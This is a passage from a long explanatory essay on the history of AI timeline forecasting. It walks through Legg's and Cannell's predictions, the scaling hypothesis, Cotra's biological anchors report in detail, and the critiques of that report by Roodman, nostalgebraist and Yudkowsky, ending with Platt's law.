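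Legg's 2025 date was partly a guess. He expected the hardware to be sufficient by about 2020, and the remaining years were his guess about how long research would take. Carl Shulman asked in the comments how he could be 90% sure of an eighteen-year window when other experts, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends gave similar dates, but admitted that his choice of whom to ask was probably biased. In 2011 he allowed for much later dates, telling an interviewer that human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no wars or disasters.

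Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, describes a talk in which Legg said what he expected by the early 2020s. Petaflop desktop computers (10^15 FLOP/s) would be widely available, researchers would have powerful algorithms in the style of deep belief networks, and many groups would be working on brain-like AGI. The groups with promising results would then get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster. Something like this happened after GPT-2, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and built it a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors.

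Legg's hardware forecasts were slightly too early. The fastest supercomputer on the standard ranking passed 10^18 FLOP/s in 2022, two years later than he forecast. A desktop with two of Nvidia's 2022 RTX 4090 cards passes a petaflop, but only with 8-bit numbers.

Legg's worst mistake was about graphics cards, the chips that made deep learning possible. In *The Teenies*, a list of predictions for the 2010s, he expected the market for them to collapse because they would become more powerful than consumers needed. Readers objected, and in January 2010 he softened the prediction. He calculated that three-dimensional displays, higher resolution and better graphics could together use about 100 times more computing power, which might keep up demand for the decade. He considered only demand from people who play games or watch films, although he had just written about using the cards to train networks.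 In the same list he predicted that more groups would start AGI projects, particularly from 2015, and that they would be better funded and more mainstream. He helped make this prediction come true by co-founding DeepMind in 2010, and OpenAI launched in December 2015.

At the end of 2011 Legg kept his dates and added a shorter-term forecast. Within eight years he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" that had learned basic vision, sound, movement and language, and could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 separate systems could do most of these things, but no single system combined them. DeepMind's Gato came closest in 2022, with one network that could play video games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Legg's interest in learning from reward was a good guide to AlphaGo but a poor one to GPT-3, which learned from text alone.

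### From Cannell's brain argument to "The Scaling Hypothesis"

In June 2015, Jacob Cannell argued in "The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine" that most of the brain is one general learning system rather than a collection of specialized modules that evolution designed separately. His evidence included experiments in which surgeons routed signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That part developed cells that respond to visual edges, and the animals could see with it. If the brain is mostly a simple learning method plus a great deal of computation and experience, engineers need to discover much less than McCarthy supposed, and could get most of the way to human-level AI by scaling up deep learning.

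Cannell therefore named the technique as well as the hardware, nine months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and almost five years before GPT-3. By then the 2012 result was public and large companies were hiring deep-learning researchers, so this took less foresight than Legg's bet. He later recalled that when he wrote the post he expected AGI in about ten years. The ferret experiments are good evidence that the cortex is flexible, but they do not show how much its learning depends on evolved structure.

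Many at OpenAI believed in scale early, though much of the evidence became public only later. Sutskever, one of its founders, had worked on the 2012 network. In a 2024 blog post about its dispute with Elon Musk, OpenAI said it had realized in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of computation. Dario Amodei, then one of its research leaders, has described an internal document from the same year that he called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In May 2018 OpenAI published a study showing that the compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, and argued that more compute predictably led to better performance. In March 2019 it said publicly that it would need to invest billions of dollars, mostly in computing. OpenAI made both statements before GPT-3 and was risking its own money on them.

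Other laboratories were finding similar patterns. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* traces the power laws to work by Corinna Cortes and colleagues in 1993, and to a 2017 paper by Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu. The Baidu team found that error fell predictably with more data in translation, speech recognition and image classification. Their paper was public more than two years before GPT-3.

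In March 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from reward, argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that over seventy years, general methods that exploit growing computation had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem, in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Building in human knowledge helps at first, he wrote, but later holds a program back. His evidence came mostly from past results, and his lesson covers two broad families of methods, search and learning, so it gave no specific reason to bet on next-word prediction. He has since argued that language models are the wrong route to AGI because they imitate people instead of learning from experience. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to the essay within days that human ingenuity still played a part. The image networks that Sutton cited as a success for computation work well partly because their designers built in the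 fact that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture.

The essayist gwern wrote "The Scaling Hypothesis" in response to GPT-3. The hypothesis is that once engineers have a design that can absorb more computation and data, larger versions will develop more sophisticated abilities without any new idea, because those abilities help them make better predictions. The essay presents this as a long-held belief of a few neural-network pioneers, which GPT-3 had confirmed. It explained GPT-3 after the fact, but it also forecast that models 100 or 1,000 times the size would keep improving, when many experts expected diminishing returns.

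| Who | Statement | Already public | What he or it expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | December 2009 | Hinton's 2006 method | Human-level AGI around 2025 to 2028, from several possible learning methods |
| Cannell | June 2015 | The 2012 image result | AGI from scaled-up deep learning, in about ten years by his later account |
| OpenAI | May 2018 to March 2019 | AlphaGo, AlphaZero | Better performance from more compute, at a cost of billions |
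| Sutton | March 2019 | GPT-2 as well | General methods that use computation win in the long run; no date |
| gwern | May 2020 | GPT-3 as well | Larger networks of the same kind keep gaining abilities; no date in the hypothesis |

### Could anyone have named the technique?

Yudkowsky has admitted that AlphaGo, AlphaZero, GPT-2 and GPT-3 went further than he expected in the direction he had argued for. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he wrote that, judging by how he felt when they appeared, he must have half-forgotten that his claims for general methods in the debate with Hanson were only a minimum. AlphaZero's mastery of three games with one method was strong evidence for his side of that debate. But in 1999 he had also expected an AGI to learn while it was thinking, rather than in a long training phase beforehand, and he was wrong about these systems.

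Yudkowsky also argues that only a handful of leading neural-network researchers, who knew things that others didn't know or didn't believe, could have picked out gradient descent a few years early. Legg was close to being such an insider, since he worked in the unit that Hinton had founded and read the deep-learning papers as they came out. Even so, he listed several candidate methods, and his favourite was the one based on Hinton's layer-by-layer training, which researchers mostly dropped after 2012. Kurzweil's 1999 prediction about neural networks shows that an outsider could guess the general family of methods, though not the design.

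Yudkowsky's claim is convincing for 2006 but much less so for 2015. He suggests a useful test: whether a method can keep turning more computation into better answers. Anyone could have ruled out support vector machines, a popular method of the 2000s that learns a boundary between categories, because they failed it. By the same test, deep networks were the obvious candidate once the 2012 result and its successors were public, and Cannell drew that conclusion from published work.

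The older hardware forecasters were right that computing power would matter, but Moravec and Kurzweil mostly did not foresee what kind of program would use it. Their critics were right that the field still needed ideas, such as the new response function and the transformer. These ideas were small compared with the theory of intelligence that McCarthy and Yudkowsky had in mind, and researchers found them partly by running many experiments on fast chips. In 2021 Yudkowsky still doubted that scaling up the GPT design would take it much further.

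## 2020: Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, step by step

OpenAI's scaling formula could not show how much computation a model would need to do what people do. Cotra (2020) used biology to estimate this in a 169-page draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI stands for transformative AI). She later said she did most of the work between May 2019, three months after GPT-2, and July 2020, a month after GPT-3. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano advised her, but she warned readers not to take the result as either man's view.

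Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when some project would be able to pay for it. In the earlier notation, she estimated R for the knowledge of 2020, let it fall as algorithms improved, and looked for the year when H would reach it. She assumed that researchers using the methods of 2020 would have two to five years to design the model, with whatever data and simulated environments they needed. A model counted as transformative if it sped up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%.

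### How much computing a brain does

The estimate starts with the brain's computing speed, which Joe Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, investigated in "How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?" (2020). One of his methods counts the signals passing through the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each of which passes on between 0.1 and 2 signals a second. Carlsmith assumed that reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, which gives about 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He also scaled up from the retina, as Moravec had, and used the physical limit on the energy efficiency of computing to put a rough ceiling on the answer. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21.

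Cotra also took 10^15 as her central figure for the brain, but assumed that a transformative model would run at about 10^16, because engineers are usually less efficient than evolution. Christiano had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that the inventions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. Her tenfold adjustment is at the bottom of that range.

### A brain-sized network and the length of a task

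Cotra put most of her weight on the idea that a transformative model would be an ordinary neural network about the size of a brain. She estimated its training compute by multiplying how fast the model runs, how long each training example lasts, and how many examples it needs:

training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8.

F is the model's running speed and P is its number of parameters. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience the model needs before the training procedure can measure whether it is doing well. She measured H in subjective seconds, each equal to what a person experiences in one second, such as reading about three words. The constant 1,700 and the exponent 0.8 are central values from her study of how much more data larger networks need.

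To find P, she noted that networks usually do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter for each output, and that a model working at human speed might produce 0.1 to 10 outputs a second. A network running at 10^16 FLOP/s would then have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had.

The horizon length was her largest source of uncertainty. A model predicting the next word has a horizon of about one word, because it gets feedback on each prediction immediately. Cotra thought a model trained on short horizons could speed up or take over more than 5% of paid work, including customer-service calls, booking appointments and routine coding. But she argued that a model able to transform the economy would have to pick up new skills about as quickly as people do, and gradient descent learns far more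 slowly. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 years of play, while professional players practise for a few years.

Cotra doubted that researchers could write by hand a learning method as efficient as a person's. She expected them to train a model to be a good learner, much as evolution had done with animals. Comparing two learners requires letting each one learn something, so if a skill takes a year to learn, each training example lasts a year. Our ancestors' generations lasted months or years, so she treated a horizon (the length of each example) in that range as the natural default.

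Her worked example was a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person, with a horizon of one hour. She assumed the model would need to be bigger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with about 3 × 10^9 parameters, and would run at 10^11 FLOP/s. The formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at her estimate of 10^17 FLOP per dollar. This would explain why nobody had built one, since few companies would pay that much for a program that learns games. The cost also means that weak results in learning to learn couldn't yet count as evidence against the approach.

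She listed several ways to shorten the horizon. People could approve each step of a long task instead of waiting for the result. A model could learn short steps of reasoning and then chain them together to make a complicated decision. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 beat human players with a horizon of about two minutes, in matches that lasted around twenty minutes, because its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

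How far such methods would help depends on a quantity that nobody can measure. Cotra imagined a training run that mixes tasks lasting one second, ten seconds and so on up to 32 years. If each length of task, starting with the shortest, uses up 80% of the remaining examples, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If it uses up 20%, the average is 4.4 years. She therefore split the possibilities into three ranges, each covering a factor of a thousand:

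- Short horizons last from 1 second to 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds.
- Medium horizons last from 17 minutes to about 12 days, with a median of 8.8 hours.
- Long horizons last from about 12 days to 32 years, with a median of one year.

Putting her central values into the formula gives about 2 × 10^32 FLOP for a 32-second horizon. Her full model draws each quantity from a wide range of values, and its median for short horizons is twenty times lower, at 10^31 FLOP. Her medians for medium and long horizons are 3 × 10^34 and 10^38. The requirement can therefore vary by seven orders of magnitude depending on how the first transformative model learns, a much wider range than Carlsmith's for the brain.

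### A lifetime, a genome and all of evolution

Cotra also considered three ways of estimating the requirement that don't assume a typical neural network. The lifetime anchor uses the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s does 10^24 FLOP in that time. That was about ten times the computation used to train AlphaStar.

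Cotra raised the lifetime anchor's figure a thousandfold, to 10^27, because GPT-3 had already read about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text without becoming as capable as a person. Babies may also inherit a feel for faces, language and physical objects that an artificial network would have to learn. Even then she found the anchor unlikely, because companies could have trained a model of that size for between $30 million and $1 billion, and none had done so.

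The genome anchor starts with the 750 megabytes of information in human DNA. Evolution searched through compact genomes that build brains, rather than through all possible brains, and researchers might be able to do something similar. Cotra assumed that the model would still run at 10^16 FLOP/s but have only one parameter per byte of the genome, or about 7.5 × 10^8. It would need far fewer training examples than a brain-sized network, though each would last between one and 32 years. The median estimate for training is 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

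She doubted that anyone could design such a model soon. Each parameter would have to control millions of operations instead of at most a hundred, which would take a much better understanding of how to build a mind. She also pointed out that mice have genomes about as large as ours. If genome size determined how much computation learning to learn takes, her video-game model would cost only two or three million dollars to train, and researchers who had tried to build such models should have succeeded already.

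The evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system since neurons first appeared about 600 million years ago. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at a time and that the average one was like a tiny worm, whose nervous system does around 10^4 FLOP/s. That gives a total of 10^25 FLOP/s, which over roughly 10^16 seconds comes to 10^41 FLOP. This is the report's median, though some summaries give 10^45.

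Cotra meant this as a soft upper bound, since she thought engineers could improve on evolution. They could use much smaller populations and test directly for intelligence, whereas an animal's survival and reproduction depend on many other things, including luck. She left the number unchanged to simplify the report and to make up for things she had omitted, such as the precursors of true neurons. She called this "an easy fudge" and said she had spent less time on evolution than on any other hypothesis.

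*A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Cotra counted the computation in animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Running a video game takes little computation compared with training the model that plays it, but an environment rich enough to produce human intelligence might take more to simulate than all the brains in it. The objection is sound, so 10^41 FLOP is not a true ceiling. However, the objection barely affects Cotra's median date, because on her assumptions nobody could afford 10^41 FLOP until about 2100.

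### Combining the estimates

Before combining the anchors, Cotra cut the probability of computing requirements that she thought the market had already ruled out. AlphaStar's training had cost about $1 million, and AI companies would have spent more on a model that could transform the economy. She gave no probability to requirements below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27, cutting the lowest values most. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and raised its median to 10^28. The argument depends on companies having known what to train, so it is stronger against 10^24 than against 10^26.

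She then gave each anchor the probability that it describes the cheapest way to train a transformative model with 2020 methods:

| Hypothesis | What it takes from biology | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | The brain's running speed | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | Running speed and the information in DNA | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
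| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | The brain's running speed | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | Running speed and the length of a generation | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | Higher than all of them | 10% |

Commentators count the anchors differently because the brain-sized network appears three times, with short, medium and long horizons. They also disagree about the weights. The report gives these three versions 20%, 30% and 15%, while CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives them 15%, 30% and 20%.

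Cotra began with the hypotheses at the bottom of the table, which required the most computation. She thought there was a 90% chance that the amount of computation evolution used, or less, would be enough, because AI already matched animals at skills such as recognizing objects with a tiny fraction of that computation. She thought there was an 80% chance that the long-horizon network, or something needing less computation, would work. She could see how someone might put that chance at one in three, but not much lower. The rest is her judgement about how well the shortcuts would work.

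The table also gives a rough median for the combined distribution. The three hypotheses with the lowest compute estimates have 35% of the weight, and the lower half of the medium-horizon hypothesis adds another 15%. If the overlapping tails roughly cancel out, a project that can afford 3 × 10^34 FLOP has about an even chance of having enough compute.

### When somebody could pay for it

Three trends close the gap between the computation projects could afford in 2020 and the computation they would need. One is the falling price of computation, which Cotra assumed would halve every 2.5 years, starting from about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and level off after improving by a factor of roughly two million between 2025 and 2100.

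She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached a limit, which she set by comparing AI with national efforts such as the Apollo programme. She reasoned that AI would be more valuable than those efforts, so a rich country might spend 1% of its annual output on it for five years. A whole project might cost about five times as much as its final training run, so that run could cost up to 1% of one year's output. If the economy grows 3% a year, spending reaches the limit in the early 2040s and then grows only as fast as the economy.

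The last trend is algorithmic progress. OpenAI reported in 2020 that the computation needed to match the 2012 image-recognition network had halved every sixteen months. Cotra expected slower progress for transformative models, with the computation they need halving about every two to three years. Researchers can train an image network repeatedly to find ways of reducing the computation it needs, but they can't practise on a transformative model that nobody can yet afford to train. She also capped the total reduction, from tenfold for the hypotheses that required the least computation to 100,000-fold for those that required the most.

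The next table multiplies these assumptions together, assuming that the computation required halves every 2.5 years as algorithms improve, that prices do not level off, and that US output was $21 trillion in 2020.

| Year | Largest training run | FLOP per dollar | Physical compute | Gain from algorithms since 2020 | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 | 2 × 10^27 |
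| 2030 | $6 billion | 2 × 10^18 | 9 × 10^27 | 16 | 1 × 10^29 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^29 | 64 | 1 × 10^31 |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 3 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^30 | 260 | 1 × 10^33 |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 1 × 10^20 | 5 × 10^31 | 1,000 | 5 × 10^34 |
| 2050 | $510 billion | 4 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^32 | 4,100 | 9 × 10^35 |

A simpler calculation gives an earlier date. Suppose a transformative model needs 10^35 FLOP, near the middle of Cotra's distribution and 12 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3's 10^23. Suppose also that effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 each year, close to the average in the table from GPT-3 to 2030. Each year then adds log₁₀ 3.6, or 0.556, orders of magnitude, so effective compute reaches 10^35 FLOP after 12/0.556, or about 22, years, around 2042.

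Cotra's median is ten years later, mostly because growth doesn't stay that fast. In the table, growth averages about 2.5 times a year from 2025 to 2040 and falls to 1.8 once spending reaches its limit, so the project can't afford 10^35 FLOP until 2046. Cotra also assumed that price declines and algorithmic gains would slow as they approached their limits, which the table leaves out. She gave a 10% probability to the case in which no anchor is enough, and counted it as no arrival this century. Without that 10%, the median would fall at a lower requirement and an earlier year.

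The full model gives the forecast that Astral Codex Ten reported, 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2031 a project could afford most of the lifetime anchor's range and the low end of the short-horizon network's. The curve rises fastest around the middle of the century, when the medium-horizon network becomes affordable. It then flattens, because the long-horizon and evolution requirements are so large and the remaining 10% of the probability is never added. Strictly, these are probabilities that somebody can afford the computation, and a project with the money might still lack the data or the skill. Cotra said in 2022 that they had been close to her overall forecast for transformative AI, because other ways of looking at the question hadn't changed her mind much.

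### Two critics and Cotra's own caveats

The economist David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, objected to the way Cotra averaged the anchors. He argued that they all measure the same thing, the computation needed for transformative AI, so they should constrain each other. A Bayesian statistician with several independent measurements of one quantity multiplies their probability distributions instead of averaging them.

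Suppose one anchor gives 10^31 FLOP and another 10^38, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Averaging the two distributions produces two humps with an overall standard deviation of four orders of magnitude. Multiplying them produces one hump centered at 10^34.5, which is unlikely under either anchor, with a standard deviation of only 1.4 orders of magnitude. Averaging leaves a real chance that transformative AI arrives within a few years and a real chance that it doesn't arrive this century, while multiplying nearly eliminates both.

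Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the anchors are rival descriptions of the first transformative model, not measurements of one object. They argued that the model can't have both a thirty-second horizon and a one-year horizon, so it makes no sense to multiply the two distributions. They were right about the arithmetic. Roodman did not recommend applying the rule mechanically, but wanted Cotra to ask what would have to be true for the anchors to agree.

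Roodman proposed a single model with two levels. At the lower level, a network learns from experience, as an animal does during its life. At the upper level, researchers try one design after another, as evolution did, and each trial requires a full training run. Cotra's model accounts for research only by assuming that a project costs five times as much as its final training run. Roodman's model is closer to how AI laboratories work, but it needs an estimate of the number of trials, which nobody had. Hanson had asked Moravec for a similar count in 1998.

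The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the report's conclusions depend heavily on its forecast of hardware prices, which Cotra had supported much less thoroughly than her estimates of the computation required. The table's assumptions support his argument. If chips had stopped getting cheaper in 2025 and everything else had stayed the same, a project could not have afforded 10^35 FLOP until the mid-2060s, about twenty years later than with the forecast price declines.

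A test by the Forecasting Research Institute also supports him. Hadshar, writing for the institute, gives the model's best guess as a 46% chance that the necessary computation will be affordable by 2050. Replacing Cotra's trends with the median forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament lowered that to about 20%. The forecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, so the drop came from their lower expectations for hardware and spending.

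When Cotra posted the *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that she had concentrated on the structure of the framework, that the particular numbers were "very much in flux", and that there might well be errors. She asked people not to circulate the main graphs on social media. She also wrote that she could respect someone who gave a 25% rather than 10% probability to none of the anchors being enough.

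Cotra noted that keeping the weight on each hypothesis fixed made her forecast later. She expected researchers to get better at shortening horizons, so that training with feedback every few minutes would be more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. A more accurate model would therefore move weight towards the short-horizon network over time.

Cotra's most important caveat was about algorithmic progress, the part of the model she had spent the least time on. Her reason for expecting slower gains than OpenAI had measured was plausible, but she had no data on transformative models to test it. If she had kept OpenAI's halving time of sixteen months, the project in the table would have reached 10^35 FLOP around 2040 instead of 2046. Later measurements found even faster algorithmic progress in language models.

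## December 2021: Yudkowsky's objections and the replies

Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* in December 2021, more than a year after Cotra's draft became public. The essay is a dialogue in which a character named Eliezer argues with an imaginary Moravec in 1988, Kurzweil around 2004, a stranger in 2006 who has added up all the computation in evolution, and finally a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy. Another character, Humbali, keeps telling Eliezer to be more humble.

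Yudkowsky wrote nearly all of his opponents' lines in the dialogue. He acknowledges the difficulty of this once, when the Open Philanthropy character claims that Cotra's model fits past progress well and the Eliezer character asks how. Yudkowsky replaces the answer with a note that he can't predict what they would say. Elsewhere the Open Philanthropy character takes positions that Cotra had not taken. It announces that the field has now found the technique that will produce AGI, although Cotra had discussed what would follow if transformative AI came by a different route. The dialogue is a good guide to Yudkowsky's opinions but not to Cotra's. The real replies came in the comments and, on 23 December, in a post by Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive.

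### One curve out of three

Yudkowsky thought AGI's eventual arrival was one of the few predictable facts about the future, because human brains prove that the problem can be solved and people keep working on it. He thought the date was much harder to predict. People foresaw aeroplanes and nuclear weapons long before anyone built them, but two years before each arrived, some people still thought it was fifty years away. Wilbur Wright later admitted telling his brother in 1901 that flight was fifty years away.

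Yudkowsky explained that a forecaster can graph only one of the three quantities in the crossing formula, the available hardware. He compared this to his joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world, because nobody knows the minimum today. Someone might calculate that it now takes an IQ of 200, that the cleverest people have 190, and that the danger therefore begins in fifteen years, but this forecast would be worthless because the 200 was made up.

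The comparison works only if forecasters know as little about AGI's computing requirement as they do about that IQ. Suppose someone accepts only the two ends of Cotra's range, 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime and 10^41 for evolution, and treats every order of magnitude in between as equally likely. On her trends for spending, chips and algorithms, effective compute reaches about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 2025 and 9 × 10^35 in 2050. This forecaster would give AGI about a 19% chance of becoming affordable by 2025, 51% between 2025 and 2050, and 30% later, with a median just before 2040. So even someone with almost no opinion about the requirement can produce a forecast, because seventeen orders of magnitude take a limited time to cross.

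The forecast does depend on both ends being right. In the dialogue, Humbali proposes a similar bracket around Moravec's estimate, with AGI unlikely before the best supercomputers do ten million operations per second and very likely to exist by the time they do ten quintillion (10^19). Yudkowsky replies that a range so wide might well contain the answer by coincidence. His own footnote supports a stronger objection. According to the footnote, ten of the TPU v4 pods that Google was using for AI in 2021 would supply 10^19 operations per second, yet nobody had AGI. Humbali's bracket was twelve orders of magnitude wide and already close to failing, because it was based on the speed of a finished mind and left out training.

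Yudkowsky was right that a careful graph of hardware adds little precision when the computing requirement is so uncertain. He went too far in concluding that not knowing one factor makes the whole calculation worthless. A forecaster needs good reason to believe the requirement lies within the estimated range, and that depends on whether any of the methods used to set the range would work.

### Twenty watts

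Moravec, the stranger and Cotra each took some quantity that biology had used and asked when engineers would have as much of it. Yudkowsky argued that the same reasoning also leads to an absurd conclusion. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so AGI should arrive when technology can supply a computer with 20 watts. People can see that this is absurd because they know that brains and chips use electricity in very different ways. He thought brains and chips used computation just as differently, and that people found the comparison of computation more natural only because they didn't know the details.

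Comparing AI training with a human lifetime can produce badly wrong forecasts. A version of Cotra's lifetime anchor based on energy instead of computation would have predicted AGI well before 2020. A brain uses about 2 × 10^10 joules, or 5.6 megawatt-hours, by the age of 32. David Patterson and colleagues at Google and Berkeley estimated that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 230 times as much.

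Astral Codex Ten illustrates the same mistake with an imaginary Victorian scientist who wants to predict when space travel will arrive. Because the Moon travels through space, he assumes that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. The *Great Eastern* is about 200 metres long in 1858, and he estimates that ships double in length every eighteen years. He puts the Moon's diameter at 350 kilometres, about a tenth of the true figure, so ships need 10.8 doublings to match it. He concludes that spaceships will arrive in 2052, the same year as Cotra's median. The essayist admits adjusting the numbers to get this result.

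Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously only if several conditions held. AI would have to improve systematically as it used more power, show insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses, and start to succeed at vision and speech as it came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power use. There would also have to be no better measure available. He thought computation met these conditions. The first has strong support from Kaplan and colleagues, who published a scaling formula in 2020 and showed that a language model's loss falls predictably as training compute rises.

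The formula only partly answers the objection. With any one kind of chip, power and computation rise together, so the loss also falls smoothly as more electricity is used. That relationship changes with every new generation of chips, while the relationship between loss and FLOP stays the same. But, as Yudkowsky argued, the relationship with FLOP changes with every new algorithm. Computation is therefore a much better measure than power, but the amount that AGI needs is still not fixed.

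Computation also differs from power and ship length because it can make up for missing knowledge, as Astral Codex Ten points out. A ship as long as the Moon is wide would not fly, but someone with a large enough computer could in principle rerun evolution until it produced intelligence. Astral Codex Ten adds that, judging by Christiano's comparisons, natural and artificial devices usually differ in efficiency by a few orders of magnitude. Those comparisons span five orders of magnitude, so they justify only a rough estimate.

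Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher who had written a study of Yudkowsky's reasoning, put the objection more carefully. He argued that evolution and human researchers search for minds in very different ways, so we can't infer anything about one from the effort the other needed until someone shows that the two are related. A commenter replied that they are related, because AI researchers study brains and copy ideas from them. Karnofsky answered that the two processes are very different, but that it is still reasonable to guess that researchers will need no more computation than evolution did.

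Karnofsky's answer is convincing for evolution, which searched blindly, but less so for a single brain, which may learn in ways engineers can't yet match. Yudkowsky's 20-watt argument refutes the view that matching a biological quantity is enough by itself, but not a forecast based on separate evidence that AI improves as that quantity grows.

### Averaging estimates that share an error

Yudkowsky gave Cotra little credit for offering several anchors and wide ranges instead of one number. He wrote that someone could find five ways to estimate the IQ of the smartest people and three ways to estimate the IQ needed to destroy the world, combine all the probability distributions, and still have nonsense. He also suspected that a long report full of alternative calculations makes readers trust the result more, when the author's uncertainty should make them discard it.

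Averaging estimates makes them more accurate when their errors are independent, but the errors in Cotra's estimates mostly weren't. Five of her six hypotheses use the same estimate of the brain's running speed. All six use the same forecasts for chip prices and spending, and similar ones for algorithmic progress. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he was uneasy that estimates seventeen orders of magnitude apart produced four dates out of six within twenty years of 2050. The shared trends explain much of this clustering, because they turn a large difference in computation into a modest difference in time.

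The essayist then changed several assumptions at once. He shifted the weights on the anchors, cut maximum spending on a training run from 1% to 0.1% of national output, lowered economic growth to 2%, assumed that chip prices would halve every 3.5 years, and used a faster rate of algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, partly because the faster algorithmic progress offset the slower hardware progress.

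Such tests can make a model look more reliable than it is. Cotra's most important mistake was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. This affected all six hypotheses, so adding anchors could not have corrected it. Yudkowsky was right in this respect, although his complaint was about the anchors themselves. Astral Codex Ten reports in its 2026 retrospective that removing every anchor except the one for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast.

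It is less clear that Cotra's caveats misled anyone. She published versions with different assumptions. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects her conservative, best-guess and aggressive estimates. Her median was 2090 in the conservative version and 2040 in the aggressive one. Her probability for 2036 ranged from 2% to 45%, with a best guess of 18%. Readers who saw those figures were unlikely to mistake 2050 for a precise result. Yudkowsky offered no evidence about how readers responded, and the reviewer at Astral Codex Ten hardly changed his mind, because Cotra's forecast was so close to what he already believed.

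### Platt's law

Yudkowsky asked whether Cotra's forecast happened to be about thirty years out, a reference to Platt's law. The law, named after the writer Charles Platt, holds that any forecast will put strong AI thirty years after the date it is made. If forecasters do this out of habit, one with enough adjustable numbers may settle on values that give thirty years because it sounds reasonable. Yudkowsky suggested that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress had been set in this way.

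He traced the law through a 1993 speech by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge cited Platt for a slightly different remark, that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the past thirty years. Vinge then said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky thought this range was the more serious forecast.

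The dates that forecasters in this debate have given for human-level AI, or for something close to it, are one small test of the law:

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | Mid-1960s | 1985 | About 20 |
| Moravec | 1978 | 2010 | 32 |
| Moravec | 1988 | About 2028 to 2038 | 40 to 50 |
| Vinge | 1993 | By 2023 | 30 |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | 2020 | 21 |
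| Moravec | 1999 | 2040 | 41 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029 | 24 |
| Legg | 2009 | 2028 (his average) | 19 |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2052 | 32 |

The median wait in the table is exactly thirty years, but the individual waits run from 19 to 50, and nine forecasts by well-known people are a poor sample. The law also poorly describes how one person's forecasts change. Moravec's dates did move later over time, but Kurzweil kept his date of 2029, so by 2021 his wait had shrunk to eight years, and Legg had kept 2025 as his most likely year since about 1999. Cotra moved her median earlier, from about 2050 to 2040, two years after her report.

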